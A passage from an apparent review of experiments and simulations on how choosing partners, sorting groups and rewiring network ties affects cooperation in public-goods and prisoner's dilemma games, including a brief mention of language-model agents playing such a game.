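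Self-sorted groups contributed about 56% of their tokens on average, and assigned groups about 60%. This gap depends on how contributions are averaged, since the paper's round-by-round figures also put self-sorted groups at roughly 60%. In a statistical model that allows for similarities within each group, session and paper, the difference was 0.4 percentage points (p = 0.94). After adjustment for punishment, group size and the return on contributions, self-sorted groups contributed 6.5 points less, which was still not significant (p = 0.35). By direct calculation, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 20 points less to about 7 points more. The data therefore provide no evidence that choosing partners raises contributions, but they cannot rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

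Guido and colleagues then asked whether cooperators were more likely to end up together when people sorted themselves. They counted anyone who gave more than half of their tokens in the first round as a cooperator, and everyone else as a free-rider. By this measure, about 68% of people were cooperators in both kinds of study. Cooperators who sorted themselves were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be in a group with a majority of cooperators than those sorted by the experimenter, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79).

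However, this is a weak test of sorting because it leaves little room to detect better sorting. If 68% of people are cooperators, random assignment would put a cooperator in a group with a cooperative majority 90% of the time in groups of three, and 76% of the time in groups of four. A majority is also a low standard, since the groups that did best in St. Gallen contained only high contributors.

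### Trends over the rounds

Contributions looked more stable when people sorted themselves. They started at about 60% in both kinds of group, then declined slightly in assigned groups and held steady or rose in self-sorted ones. This was the main result of an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 241 groups from nine papers. In that version, Guido and colleagues wrote that self-sorting backed by institutions prevented the usual decay, while sorting by the experimenter did not.

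Most of the contrast comes from later rounds, when few of the assigned studies were still running:

| Rounds | Self-sorted, average contribution | Assigned, average contribution | Self-sorted papers with data | Assigned papers with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58% | 61% | 7 | 5 |
| 11–15 | 59% | 47% | 7 | 2 |
| 16–20 | 57% | 52% | 7 | 1 |
| 21–32 | 69% | none | 3 | 0 |

Only the first ten rounds include data from all 12 papers, and in those rounds the assigned groups did slightly better. The average for assigned groups jumps from 46% in round 15 to 63% in round 16 because one of the last two papers drops out. The high figures after round 20 come entirely from experiments in which people could choose a group with punishment. When Guido and colleagues allowed for similarities within each paper, the decline in assigned groups was only marginally significant, and self-sorted groups showed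 no significant change.

### Why punishment seems to work better in chosen groups

Punishment made a much larger difference to contributions in self-sorted groups than in assigned ones. In assigned groups, contributions were about 7 points higher with punishment, a difference not distinguishable from zero. In self-sorted groups, the difference was about 50 points larger.

Most of this gap reflects who joined which group. In the self-sorted experiments with punishment, people could also join a group without it, and free-riders did. Guido and colleagues found that these groups without punishment contributed about 35 points less than other groups. When they model these groups separately, the extra effect of punishment in self-sorted groups shrinks from 50 points to 17 and is only marginally significant. The extra effect disappears when they count punishment as present for everyone who could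 have chosen it. They conclude that punishment works in these experiments by letting cooperators get away from free-riders.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Gürerk and co-authors' original experiment, where average contributions across the whole population roughly doubled. Part of the difference may arise because each group counts once per round, however small it is. In the last round of that experiment, only six of the 84 people were in groups without punishment, but counting the two kinds of group equally lowers the average contribution from 18.1 tokens to 11.3.

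The figure for assigned groups comes from a single paper, by Gächter and Thöni, who also ran their experiment with punishment. In sorted groups, high contributors hardly used punishment and contributed as much without it. Low contributors punished each other more than anyone else, but still contributed only 8.8 tokens on average. In random groups, punishment raised contributions from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens, and even the least cooperative third contributed 14.1. The pooled data leave out these random groups, so they show only that punishment adds little once an experimenter has separated people by type, not that it fails whenever an experimenter forms the groups.

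The gap between 8.8 and 14.1 tokens also suggests a drawback of separation. Free-riders respond more to punishment in mixed groups than in groups of only free-riders, so separating them from cooperators may remove the people who could have changed their behaviour.

Free-riders in the pooled data contributed an extra 50% of their tokens when groups were self-sorted and could punish, and they were also more likely to be in groups with a cooperative majority. Guido and colleagues describe this as reform, and it is the one clear advantage they find for self-sorting. But they acknowledge that some people who contribute little at first may be cautious conditional cooperators rather than free-riders. The same may be true of the people Charness and Yang counted as redeemed.

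### How far the comparison can be trusted

The pooled studies did not randomly assign people to choose their partners or to have partners chosen for them. The two sets of studies differ in their students, payoffs, group sizes and number of rounds, and with only 12 papers a statistical model can adjust for only a few of these differences. Guido and colleagues also point out that most of the studies with assigned groups measured cooperativeness in one-off games, which may have produced purer groups than players could form themselves. Groups that an experimenter sorted less carefully might not have matched the self-sorted ones.

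The distinction between the two categories is also unclear. The self-sorted papers include a 2013 experiment by Susana Cabrera and co-authors, in which people were promoted or relegated between teams according to their contributions. Gunnthorsdottir and co-authors used a similar method in 2010, but the survey classifies their experiment as sorting by the experimenter.

A direct test avoids both problems. Guido, Romaniuc and Putterman (2025), in *A comparison of endogenous and exogenous group formation to increase cooperation*, formed groups of like-minded people either by the players' own choice or by the experimenter's. They expected the chosen groups of cooperators to do better because their members had a say in forming them. The results did not support this, in line with the pooled data.

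Choice did seem to matter in a different kind of game. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015), Luisa Herbst, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath had three players compete for a prize and gave some the chance to form an alliance. Allies who had chosen each other coped better with the temptation to let their partner do the work than allies whom the experimenters had forced together. But players who intended to put in above-average effort preferred to compete alone, and when forced into an alliance they tried even harder while their partners did less. The two kinds of alliance therefore contained different people, so the advantage of the chosen alliances may not come from the choice itself.

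The pool also has no experiments with expulsion votes or with free movement alone, so it can't be used to compare those rules with assignment. It leaves out two-person games and networks, where a player can drop one partner and keep the others.

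## Rewiring ties in simulations and in an experiment with 785 people

In a network, each player has their own partners, called neighbours, who need not play with each other. A cooperator can therefore drop one free-rider and keep everyone else, without leaving a group or winning a vote. How much this helps depends on how fast players can change their ties compared with how fast they change their behaviour.

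### A model in which ties and behaviour both change

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents. Each agent starts with 30 ties to random others, and half of the agents are cooperators. An agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. In the hardest version of the game, cooperating costs 1 and gives the neighbour 2.

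The simulation consists of two kinds of step, repeated many times. In an imitation step, a random agent compares itself with a random neighbour. Each of them adds up its earnings from all its ties, and the first agent copies the neighbour's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.005 × *d*)),

where *d* is how much more the neighbour earns. Suppose that both agents have 30 ties, 15 of them to cooperators. A cooperator then earns 0 and a defector earns 30, so a cooperator copies a defector 54% of the time and a defector copies a cooperator 46% of the time. The advantage is small, but over many steps it is enough to eliminate the cooperators.

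In a rewiring step, two neighbours reconsider their tie. Every agent earns more from a cooperator than from a defector, so every agent wants cooperators as neighbours. This leads to three cases:

- Two cooperators keep their tie.
- If a cooperator has a tie to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector doesn't. The same formula settles the dispute, in favour of whoever earns more most of the time. In the example, the cooperator wins 46% of the time, and then swaps the defector for one of the defector's other neighbours.
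- If both are defectors, both want to leave. The formula decides which of them gets to move the tie to one of the other's neighbours.

*W* is the ratio of rewiring steps to imitation steps. At *W* = 0 the ties never change, and at *W* = 4 four out of five steps are rewiring steps. The total number of ties stays the same, and no agent can lose its last tie, so free-riders can lose partners but can't be completely isolated.

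Santos and colleagues stress that the agents keep no record of past behaviour and know nothing about agents they have no tie to, including the one they are about to connect with. The agents switch their tie from a defector to one of its neighbours because the defector has also been looking for cooperators, so its neighbours are more likely than strangers to be cooperators.

The two more demanding assumptions are that agents can see a neighbour's total earnings and that they always know whether a neighbour is a cooperator. In Bergstrom's model with imperfect labels, cooperators could not do better than defectors at these payoffs when one label in five was wrong.

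The agents also never look ahead, so the threat of losing a tie doesn't lead any defector to cooperate. Defectors change only by copying a neighbour, and they are more likely to copy a cooperator who earns more than they do.

### What happens as rewiring speeds up

When ties are fixed, defectors take over, as they would if everyone met at random. As *W* rises, cooperation survives in harder games. With 30 ties per agent, cooperators wipe out defectors even in the hardest game once *W* is above about 4.

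Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues (2006) found that natural selection favours a lone cooperator on a fixed network only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the average number of ties. With 30 ties, the benefit must be more than 30 times the cost. In Santos and colleagues' model, a benefit of twice the cost is enough, although their simulations start with half the population cooperating, which is easier than starting with a single cooperator.

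The critical value of *W* rises with the number of ties, because each agent has more of them to adjust. It also rises when agents respond more strongly to differences in earnings, since defectors then spread faster before cooperators can cut ties with them. Near the critical value, only a few cooperators survive and they collect a very large number of ties. Above it, more cooperators compete for the same ties, so the ties are spread more evenly.

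Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, modelled the extreme case in which ties adjust instantly. Each agent in a very large population has a level of cooperation between 0 (never) and 1 (always). The strength of a tie is the average of the two agents' levels, so it is 1 between two full cooperators and one half between a full cooperator and a full defector, while two full defectors have no tie. Agents gradually move towards the levels of others, and faster towards those who earn more.

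Suppose that a share *m* of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect. Averaged over all possible partners, a cooperator receives *bm* and pays *c*(1 + *m*)/2, while a defector receives *bm*/2 and pays nothing. The cooperator therefore earns more if

(*b* − *c*) × *m* > *c*.

To get ahead, cooperators need to make up more than a quarter of the population if the benefit is five times the cost, and more than half if it is three times the cost. If it is twice the cost, they can never get ahead.

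Once imitation has pulled everyone's level together, the condition changes. An agent who becomes slightly more cooperative than the rest gets slightly stronger ties, but has higher costs on its existing ties and further costs for the added strength. For each small increase, the gain is proportional to *b*/2 and the cost to *c* + *c*/2, so more cooperation is worthwhile only if *b* is more than 3*c*. Russell and colleagues find the same threshold in their simulations. Compared with a network where everyone is equally tied to everyone else, instant adjustment makes little difference below the threshold and a large difference above it.

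Agents in Santos and colleagues' model needed a benefit of only twice the cost, probably because a cooperator there can completely replace a defector with a new partner, whereas here the tie to the defector only weakens to half strength.

Without random variation, the whole population ends up at a single level of cooperation. When Russell and colleagues added small random changes to the agents' levels and set the benefit at three times the cost, most agents settled near 0.8, compared with near zero when ties were equal. The proof that levels settle requires much larger random changes than the simulations used, so the result for small changes rests on numerical evidence.

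### The experiment with 785 people

In both models, faster rewiring never harms cooperation. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested changeable ties on 785 people in 40 sessions of about 20 each. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each possible tie had a 20% chance of existing at the start, so players began with about four neighbours on average.

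In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100 points, or paid nothing and gave nothing. Players made one choice for all their neighbours, so they could not punish a free-rider by defecting without also hurting neighbours who cooperated. Each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, so a game had an expected length of five rounds and players could not plan to defect in the last one.

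In two of the four conditions, players could change their ties. After each round, the software picked 10% or 30% of all pairs at random, whether or not the two had a tie. It told one member of the pair what the other had done in the last round, and let that person make or cut a tie without the other's consent.

| Condition | Pairs offered a change after each round | Chance per round that a player can cut a particular neighbour | Cooperation over the game |
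|---|---|---|---|
| Random new ties every round | none | none | fell |
| Fixed ties | 0% | none | fell |
| Rare changes | 10% | 5% | fell |
| Frequent changes | 30% | 15% | held steady |

In later rounds, players cooperated significantly more when ties changed often than when ties were fixed or changed rarely. They tended to cut ties to defectors and form ties with cooperators, so cooperators ended up with more cooperative neighbours. The separation was partial, because many players still had ties to both types.

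### Why the number of ties matters

Cooperators can also gain from having more ties. The table shows earnings for one round.

| Ties | Neighbours who cooperate | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 (50%) | 0 | 200 |
| 8 | 4 (50%) | 0 | 400 |
| 8 | 6 (75%) | 200 | 600 |
| 12 | 9 (75%) | 300 | 900 |

A cooperator with eight ties, 75% of them to cooperators, earns 200 points, and so does a defector with four ties, half of them to cooperators. Their shares of cooperative neighbours differ by 0.25, half of what Bergstrom's rule requires when the benefit is twice the cost. The rule assumes that both types have the same number of partners, but here the cooperator has twice as many, which makes up for earning 25 points per tie when the defector earns 50.

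The table also shows that anyone who defects for a round saves 50 points per tie, so the temptation grows with the number of ties. A rough calculation suggests why 10% of pairs was too few to counter it. It assumes that the 19 other players all cooperate, connect with anyone who cooperated in the last round and cut anyone who did not. With 30% of pairs, each of them has a 15% chance of deciding whether to have a tie with a given player. A player who defects once therefore ends the round with about 2.9 fewer ties than if they had cooperated, because some neighbours leave and some potential neighbours decline to connect. The ties gradually return if the player goes back to cooperating. Allowing for that and for the chance that the game ends, the player loses about 260 points in later rounds, which is more than defecting saves for anyone with five ties or fewer.

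With 10% of pairs, the same defection costs only about 136 points, so it is profitable for anyone with three or more ties, and players started with about four. Even with 30% of pairs, defecting becomes profitable again once a player has six ties, so purely selfish players would not have kept cooperating as the network became denser.

Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when players could change their ties. Their participants played a separate repeated game with each partner, so they could retaliate against one without hurting the rest. Breaking ties therefore seems to increase cooperation even when players can already punish partners individually. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment, participants mostly broke ties with defectors.

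In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had eight language-model agents play a similar game for 16 rounds. Agents could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each one $0.10, and they could change their ties. Groups of eight Mistral agents always cooperated and gained ties, while groups of eight Phi3 agents cooperated in 32% to 43% of their choices, depending on the starting network. Ties could change in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether rewiring made the agents more cooperative.

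### What dropped players do next

Rand told the Harvard Gazette (*Nice guys can finish first*, 2011) that players who had not cooperated at first were twice as likely to start after others cut ties with them. Chance determined which pairs could change their ties, so some defectors kept their neighbours by luck, which makes it more plausible that losing ties caused the switch. But players who switched may not have reformed, and games of about five rounds left little time to find out.

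Cooperation might also have risen because people copied their neighbours. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, reanalysed the data to see how a player's choice depended on what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Over all rounds, defectors were more likely to start cooperating when more of their neighbours cooperated, and cooperators were more likely to start defecting when more of their neighbours defected. The second effect was stronger. When players could change ties frequently, a defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about four times as high if all neighbours had cooperated as if none had, and a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about 13 times as high if none had cooperated as if all had.

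In the early rounds with frequent changes, however, defectors switched to cooperation at much the same rate whatever their neighbours did. Their neighbours' behaviour began to matter significantly in round five, after the number of ties had stopped growing. The more new neighbours a player had just gained, the less the other neighbours' behaviour mattered. Jordan and colleagues think that these defectors were trying to attract new cooperative partners, which makes cooperating worthwhile even for someone surrounded by free-riders. Their explanation fits the calculation above, in which most of the loss from defecting with four ties comes from the 15 people who are not yet neighbours.

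Jordan and colleagues expected the same reasoning to stop cooperators from turning to defection, since a cooperator with defecting neighbours could keep cooperating and wait to replace them. Instead, defection spread in every condition from the beginning. They suggest that people wanted to retaliate and could not count on a chance to cut the tie. Even with frequent changes, a cooperator could cut the tie to a particular defector in only 15% of rounds, so the first chance would come after nearly seven rounds on average, and the game usually ended sooner. Defecting was the only immediate response, and it hurt every neighbour, including the cooperative ones.

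The results also bear on the rule in Santos and colleagues' model that agents copy neighbours who earn more. In three earlier experiments with fixed ties, players could see how much their neighbours earned, and cooperation did not spread between neighbours. Rand and colleagues' players saw only what their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suspect that seeing defectors earn more discouraged people from copying cooperators, though the payoffs also differed between the experiments.

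### When ties change too fast

If cooperators defect because they can't escape free-riders quickly enough, more frequent changes to ties should help. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested nine rates of change, from 0% to 100% of pairs per round, on 1,529 people in 90 sessions. The payoffs and the rule for changing ties were the same as in Rand and colleagues' experiment. Games lasted 15 rounds, but players did not know this or the rate of change. About 65% of players cooperated in the first round.

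Cooperation held up best when 70% of pairs could change, and declined at 0%, 30% and 100%. The decline at 30% appears to contradict Rand and colleagues, who found steady cooperation at that rate. Game length may explain the difference, since only about one in nine of their games should have lasted beyond ten rounds.

At first, ties were scarce, and many people connected with defectors just to have more neighbours. As their ties multiplied, they became more selective, refusing new ties with defectors and cutting old ones. At every rewiring rate above zero, the network ended up with 60% to 70% of all possible ties, or about ten per player. Each player makes a single choice that applies to all neighbours, so a cooperator with ten ties spends 500 points a round.

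When few pairs could change, cooperators formed more ties with defectors than they cut. When 70% to 90% of pairs could change, they cut more than they formed. When all pairs could change, cooperators quickly cut their early ties to defectors, but the defectors kept reconnecting with them. Shirado and colleagues call this an arms race, and it resembles the chase between groups in Karlsruhe. Cooperators who could not get away from defectors eventually defected themselves.

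Shirado and colleagues also estimated how an average player responds to the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. The figures below follow from their formula.

| Neighbours who cooperated | Chance that a cooperator defects next | Chance that a defector cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 10% |
| 25% | 70% | 18% |
| 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 75% | 16% | 43% |
| 100% | 5% | 59% |

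A cooperator is more likely than not to defect when fewer than 41.7% of their neighbours cooperate, while a defector is more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86% do. So if everyone had the same mix of neighbours, cooperation would slowly fall from 65% to below 20%. Sorting can prevent this by giving cooperators neighbours who cooperate more than average.

The rule for making ties limits how much sorting can achieve. Suppose cooperators always cut ties with defectors and defectors always form ties with cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector are picked to update their tie, one of them is chosen at random to decide, so in the long run they are tied half the time, however often pairs are picked. Each cooperator is then tied to every other cooperator and to half of the defectors. By direct calculation, a defector in such a network earns more than a cooperator in every round.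 With 11 cooperators and six defectors, a defector earns 550 points from ties to cooperators and a cooperator earns 350.

If a new tie required both players' consent, the cooperators in this example would refuse all defectors and earn 500 points each, while the defectors would earn nothing. Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that their results would probably have differed under such a rule. In an earlier experiment that required consent, cooperation increased with the frequency of changes. They chose the one-sided rule because most theoretical models assume it, and because people tend to drop out of online games that make them wait for each other's approval.

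Some defectors kept defecting whatever their neighbours did, and losing ties seemed to have no effect on them. Shirado and colleagues consider these players especially harmful when ties change very often, because cooperators who cannot get rid of them start to defect, and defection spreads. Under the one-sided rule, losing ties did persistent defectors little harm, since they could replace them whenever they were randomly given the choice.

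### Hesitant and determined free-riders

Free-riders who might start cooperating and those who won't both defect in a given round, but they may take different amounts of time to decide. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, treated a slow decision as a sign of inner conflict. The data came from an earlier experiment on inequality with 1,462 people in 80 sessions. The payoffs were the same as in Rand and colleagues' game. After each of the ten rounds, 30% of pairs had a chance to change whether they were connected, and a new tie needed both players' agreement.

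Half of all decisions took less than about four seconds. Players who took longer to decide were more likely to switch between cooperating and defecting in the next round. Taking 2.7 times as long was associated with 44% higher odds of cooperating next for a defector and 24% lower odds of cooperating again for a cooperator. These estimates control for each player's general tendency to cooperate, the round and their neighbours' behaviour.

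Decision time was also related to the ties players accepted. Zhu counted a decision to cooperate as slow if it was in the slower half of all decisions to cooperate, and classified decisions to defect the same way.

| Player's last decision | Accepted a tie with a cooperator | Accepted a tie with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Fast defection | 90% | 62% |
| Slow defection | 84% | 50% |
| Fast cooperation | 92% | 19% |
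| Slow cooperation | 89% | 23% |

The 23% in the last row is uncertain because Zhu also reports the underlying count as 491 out of 4,065, which is 12% and would reverse the comparison with fast cooperators. The statistical model supports the higher figure, but the difference disappears if the model lets the effect of decision time vary over the rounds.

Cooperators did most of the sorting by turning down about four out of five defectors. Many defectors also refused to connect with other defectors, although a free-rider loses nothing from such a tie and could gain if the other player later cooperated. Defectors who had hesitated refused most often. Zhu suggests that a defector who is thinking of cooperating would find it harder to do so among other defectors.

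Cutting off every defector may therefore also cut off people who were about to change. Zhu describes two earlier experiments on this problem. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2020) found that giving people extra chances to cut ties raised cooperation. Encouraging random ties between cooperators and defectors lowered it, because a new defecting neighbour usually harmed a cooperator more than the tie helped the defector. Kevin McKee and co-authors (2023) trained a computer program to recommend ties based on players' past behaviour, and cooperation rose. The program tended to bring cooperators and defectors together in early rounds and separate them later.

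Zhu proposes using decision time to identify which defectors are worth connecting with cooperators. Slow defectors were more likely than fast ones to cooperate in the next round, but the data do not show whether they kept cooperating or whether an extra cooperative neighbour would have helped them do so.

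## Choosing partners by name in 24-player networks

When software offers tie changes to random pairs, a cooperator who wants to drop a particular free-rider may wait many rounds for the chance. Wang and colleagues let players choose which ties to cut and whom to approach. They ran 94 games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 24 players and 12 rounds.

Everyone began with five partners. In the main set of 82 games, players started in four separate groups of six in half of the conditions and with random ties in the other half. Each round, players made one choice that applied to all their partners. The payoffs were the 4, 7, 1 and −1 from the earlier examples, so a cooperator lost 1 point for each tie to a defector. Players could see everyone's choices from the last five rounds, including those of people they had no tie to.

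At fixed intervals, players could also change their ties. With each change, a player could either cut a tie without anyone's consent or propose one to a chosen player, who could refuse. A refused proposal still used up the change, so players had a reason to approach people who were likely to accept.

### How few changes are enough

When players could change ties after every round or every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100%, while it declined in networks with fixed ties. Near the end, cooperation in the changeable networks collapsed to the same level as in the fixed ones. The table shows which conditions had significantly more cooperation than fixed ties over the whole game.

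| When players could change ties | Changes allowed each time | Total changes per player | More cooperation, starting in groups of six | More cooperation, starting with random ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every round | 1, 3 or 5 | 11, 33 or 55 | yes | yes |
| After every third round | 1, 3 or 5 | 3, 9 or 15 | yes | yes |
| Once, after round six | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Once, after round six | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | no | yes |

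Earlier work, including Rand and colleagues' experiment, had suggested that changeable ties help cooperation only above a critical rate. Wang and colleagues found large gains even at one change every three rounds, and smaller ones as the rate rose further. Rand and colleagues' version with rare changes had no effect, although by direct calculation it gave the average player almost one chance per round to change a tie, nearly three times as many as in Wang and colleagues' game. But those chances fell on random pairs, so they rarely let a player cut a particular neighbour, while Wang and colleagues' players could cut any neighbour at the next opportunity. The payoffs and the rules for forming ties also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

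The experiment doesn't rule out a threshold at an even lower rate. It had only about four games per condition, too few to tell a small effect from none. Timing also seems to matter, since three changes spread over the game raised cooperation in networks that started as groups of six, while five changes halfway through did not raise it significantly.

Cooperation was higher from the start, even when nobody could change a tie until after round three. Sorting cannot explain this, because the players still had their original partners. They must have expected consequences in later rounds, such as losing partners if they defected or attracting new ones if they cooperated.

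More frequent chances to change partners do not always increase cooperation. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*, had students in Singapore play in networks of 12 that started fully connected. The software offered changes to random pairs, and new ties needed consent. When players had accurate information about each other, raising the share of pairs offered a change from 9% to 50% per round increased the share of pairs in mutual cooperation only from 24% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Players who were offered frequent changes had about 63% lower odds of cutting ties with a neighbour who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds. Gallo and colleagues had expected this, because a player who will soon get another chance to cut a tie can wait.

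### Avoiding free-riders instead of cutting them

Wang and colleagues measured separation by comparing the actual ties with those expected if the players were shuffled around the same network. For most of the game, cooperators had more ties with each other, and fewer with defectors, than expected by chance. Defectors had about as many ties with each other as they would by chance.

Cutting ties contributed little to this separation, as only 10% of all changes were cuts. Cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals and rarely cut those ties later. They avoided defectors mainly by refusing the other proposals and by proposing ties to other cooperators. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose ties to other defectors as to cooperators, perhaps because they expected cooperators to refuse.

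A cooperator can reasonably accept a tie with a defector in the hope that the defector will change. The cooperator loses 1 point if the partner defects and gains 4 if the partner cooperates, and so gains on average if the chance of cooperation is above one in five. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, a defector with equal numbers of cooperating and defecting neighbours had a 29% chance of cooperating in the next round.

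But these ties made the network very dense. In the games with three or five changes per round, nearly everyone was tied to everyone else by round four. Players had almost no ties left to add, so cutting one no longer meant giving up the chance to form another. Even so, when a few players began to defect in later rounds, cooperators usually responded by defecting themselves, and defection spread.

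Jordan and colleagues explained similar behaviour in Rand's data by pointing out that players could not count on a chance to cut the tie. That explanation doesn't work here, because players could cut any tie after each round. A calculation suggests another reason. Take a cooperator with ties to all 23 other players, three of whom defect:

- If the player keeps cooperating, the round pays 77 points.
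- If the player cuts the three defectors and cooperates with the rest, it pays 80.
- If the player defects, it pays 143.

A cooperator gains 3 points by cutting ties with the defectors and 66 by defecting. The network's density makes cooperation profitable for everyone, but it also makes defection very tempting. A few exploitative partners hardly affect a cooperator's earnings.

### What makes cutting worthwhile

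Wang and colleagues attributed the lack of cuts to the payoffs. A player with a limited number of changes has to choose between cutting a bad tie and adding a good one. Under the original payoffs, a cooperator who cuts a defector saves 1 point a round, while a new tie with a cooperator earns 4. The new tie is the better choice unless the other player has more than a three-quarters chance of refusing it.

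They therefore changed two payoffs in a second set of 12 games. A cooperator now lost 5 points to a defector instead of 1, and two defectors lost 1 point each instead of gaining 1. The table shows what a single change is worth per round, assuming the other player accepts a proposal and nobody changes their behaviour.

| Change | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator adds a tie with a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
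| A cooperator cuts a tie with a defector | 1 | 5 |
| A defector adds a tie with a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| A defector cuts a tie with another defector | −1 | 1 |

Cutting a tie with a defector was now worth more to a cooperator than forming any new tie. Accepting a defector's proposal also became much riskier, because by the same calculation as before, it is worthwhile only if the chance of cooperation is above 56%.

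In a game with fixed partners, only the differences between payoffs matter. When players can cut ties, each payoff also matters relative to the outside option, which in this game is the zero they earn from having no tie. If every payoff were 2 points lower (2, 5, −1 and −3), players with fixed ties would face the same choice, but cutting a defector would save a cooperator 3 points, while a new cooperative tie would earn only 2.

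Under the modified payoffs, cooperation reached or approached 100%. In seven of the nine games with changeable ties, it was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Allowing one change per round greatly increased cooperation compared with fixed ties. Allowing 23 changes, enough for a player to cut or propose a tie with every other player, increased it only slightly more than allowing five. Cuts rose to 22% of all changes.

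Most of this extra cutting came near the end, when defection began to spread and players dropped ties as fast as they could. Separation between cooperators and defectors also increased sharply then. For most of the game there were few defectors to separate from, so cooperation did not depend on steady cutting. The prospect of losing partners may have been enough to sustain it. A player who defects alone in a fully connected network earns 161 points that round instead of 92. But each of the 23 partners can then use a single change to drop the defector, who would earn nothing in the next round. The outcome was not obvious in advance, because a larger loss from exploitation also gives players more reason to defect before somebody else does.

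The second set of games does not show which of the two new payoffs mattered. Gallo and colleagues suspect that the original payoffs also affected the sorting, because even mutual defection paid something, which gave players an incentive to form too many ties.

In experiments reported in *Dissertation abstract* (Ule, 2006), players also retaliated against free-riders by excluding them, even when this cost the players money. Cooperation averaged between 66% and 93% when people could select partners, compared with 35% when they could not. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, a tie with a defector costs a cooperator nothing, so the cooperator gains from cutting it only if that makes room for a better partner. Earlier experiments with the same payoffs had found that cooperation could emerge and last when players could change ties and see each other's past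 actions. Payoffs that favour cutting ties with defectors therefore help cooperation, but it can last without them.

### The final round and the repeat players

The threat of losing partners should fail in the last round and then weaken in the rounds before it. Suppose a player in round 11, under the modified payoffs, expects everyone to defect in round 12. The player would then lose 1 point for each remaining tie, so losing partners is no punishment for defecting now. If everyone reasoned this way, they would defect from the first round and cut as many ties as they could. Under the original payoffs they would also defect throughout, but they would keep adding ties because mutual defection earns each player 1 point.

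Players did neither for most of the game, but the late collapse suggests that much of their cooperation depended on having rounds left to play. The collapse also limits what we can learn from the experiment about reform. The average includes all 24 players, so cooperation near 100% means that people who would have defected in a fixed network were cooperating. They had adapted to the rules of the game, and many defected again near the end.

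Leaving the end open does not completely remove the problem. Gallo and colleagues' games lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 50% chance of stopping, yet cooperation still changed in the last rounds. Among Ule's participants, too, cooperation was high and rising until the last few periods.

Wang and colleagues' 94 games involved only 108 different people, which works out to about 21 games each on average, though some people played many games and others only one. People who come back often may be unusually cooperative, or may learn habits that new players don't have. Wang and colleagues ran the conditions in random order and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people, between games and in how many games a person had already played. The gap between changeable and fixed ties remained after these adjustments, but the model cannot show whether a different pool of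 people would have cooperated as much. The comparison between the two sets of payoffs is also weaker than the comparisons within each set. Wang and colleagues chose the modified payoffs in response to the first results, so players in those games had probably had more practice.

To study how cooperation changes with much more practice, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with a randomly assigned partner in each game. For about the first seven days, people defected earlier and earlier within each game, but then this shift stopped. About 60% of players had learned to defect shortly before the end. The other 40% almost always cooperated until their partner defected, although they earned less than the rest.

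Wang and colleagues' players had on average about as much practice as Mao's participants got in a single day, when defection was still shifting earlier. With more games, the collapse might have begun earlier and then settled. Mao's participants could not choose their partners, so it is unclear whether partner choice would have helped the 40% find each other. If it had, they might have kept cooperating to the end.

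### A core of cooperators

Players in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to treat all their partners alike. Experimenters often impose this rule because, without it, the network becomes a collection of separate two-person games.

Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2012), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, dropped this rule. They ran four sessions at Korea University with 150 people and told everyone that the game would last 20 rounds. In each round, players could propose to up to 20 others, and two people played only if both had proposed in that round. Players knew only how their own recent partners had treated them.

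Mutual cooperation earned 75 points, mutual defection 25, and cooperating with a defector nothing. Players with *k* ties lost 4.4(*k* − 1)² points in two sessions and twice that in the other two. At the lower rate, a cooperator with six ties, one of them to a defector, would gain about 40 points a round by dropping the defector but only about 27 by adding a seventh tie, to a cooperator. Players could therefore gain a lot by cutting ties to defectors, and doing so didn't use up a proposal.

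Players dropped defectors. About 96% of ties in which both players cooperated continued to the next round, compared with 21% of ties between a cooperator and a defector and 14% of ties between two defectors. Defectors also left, often abandoning partners who had cooperated with them. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the defectors expected these partners to refuse them next time. Defecting and then leaving is the hit-and-run play found in models where players can leave.

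Cooperation rose from about 54% in the first round to between 73% and 83% in round 17, depending on the session, and then fell to 21% in the last round. The experiment had no version with fixed partners, so the evidence that partner choice caused the rise comes from comparison with other experiments, where cooperation usually falls.

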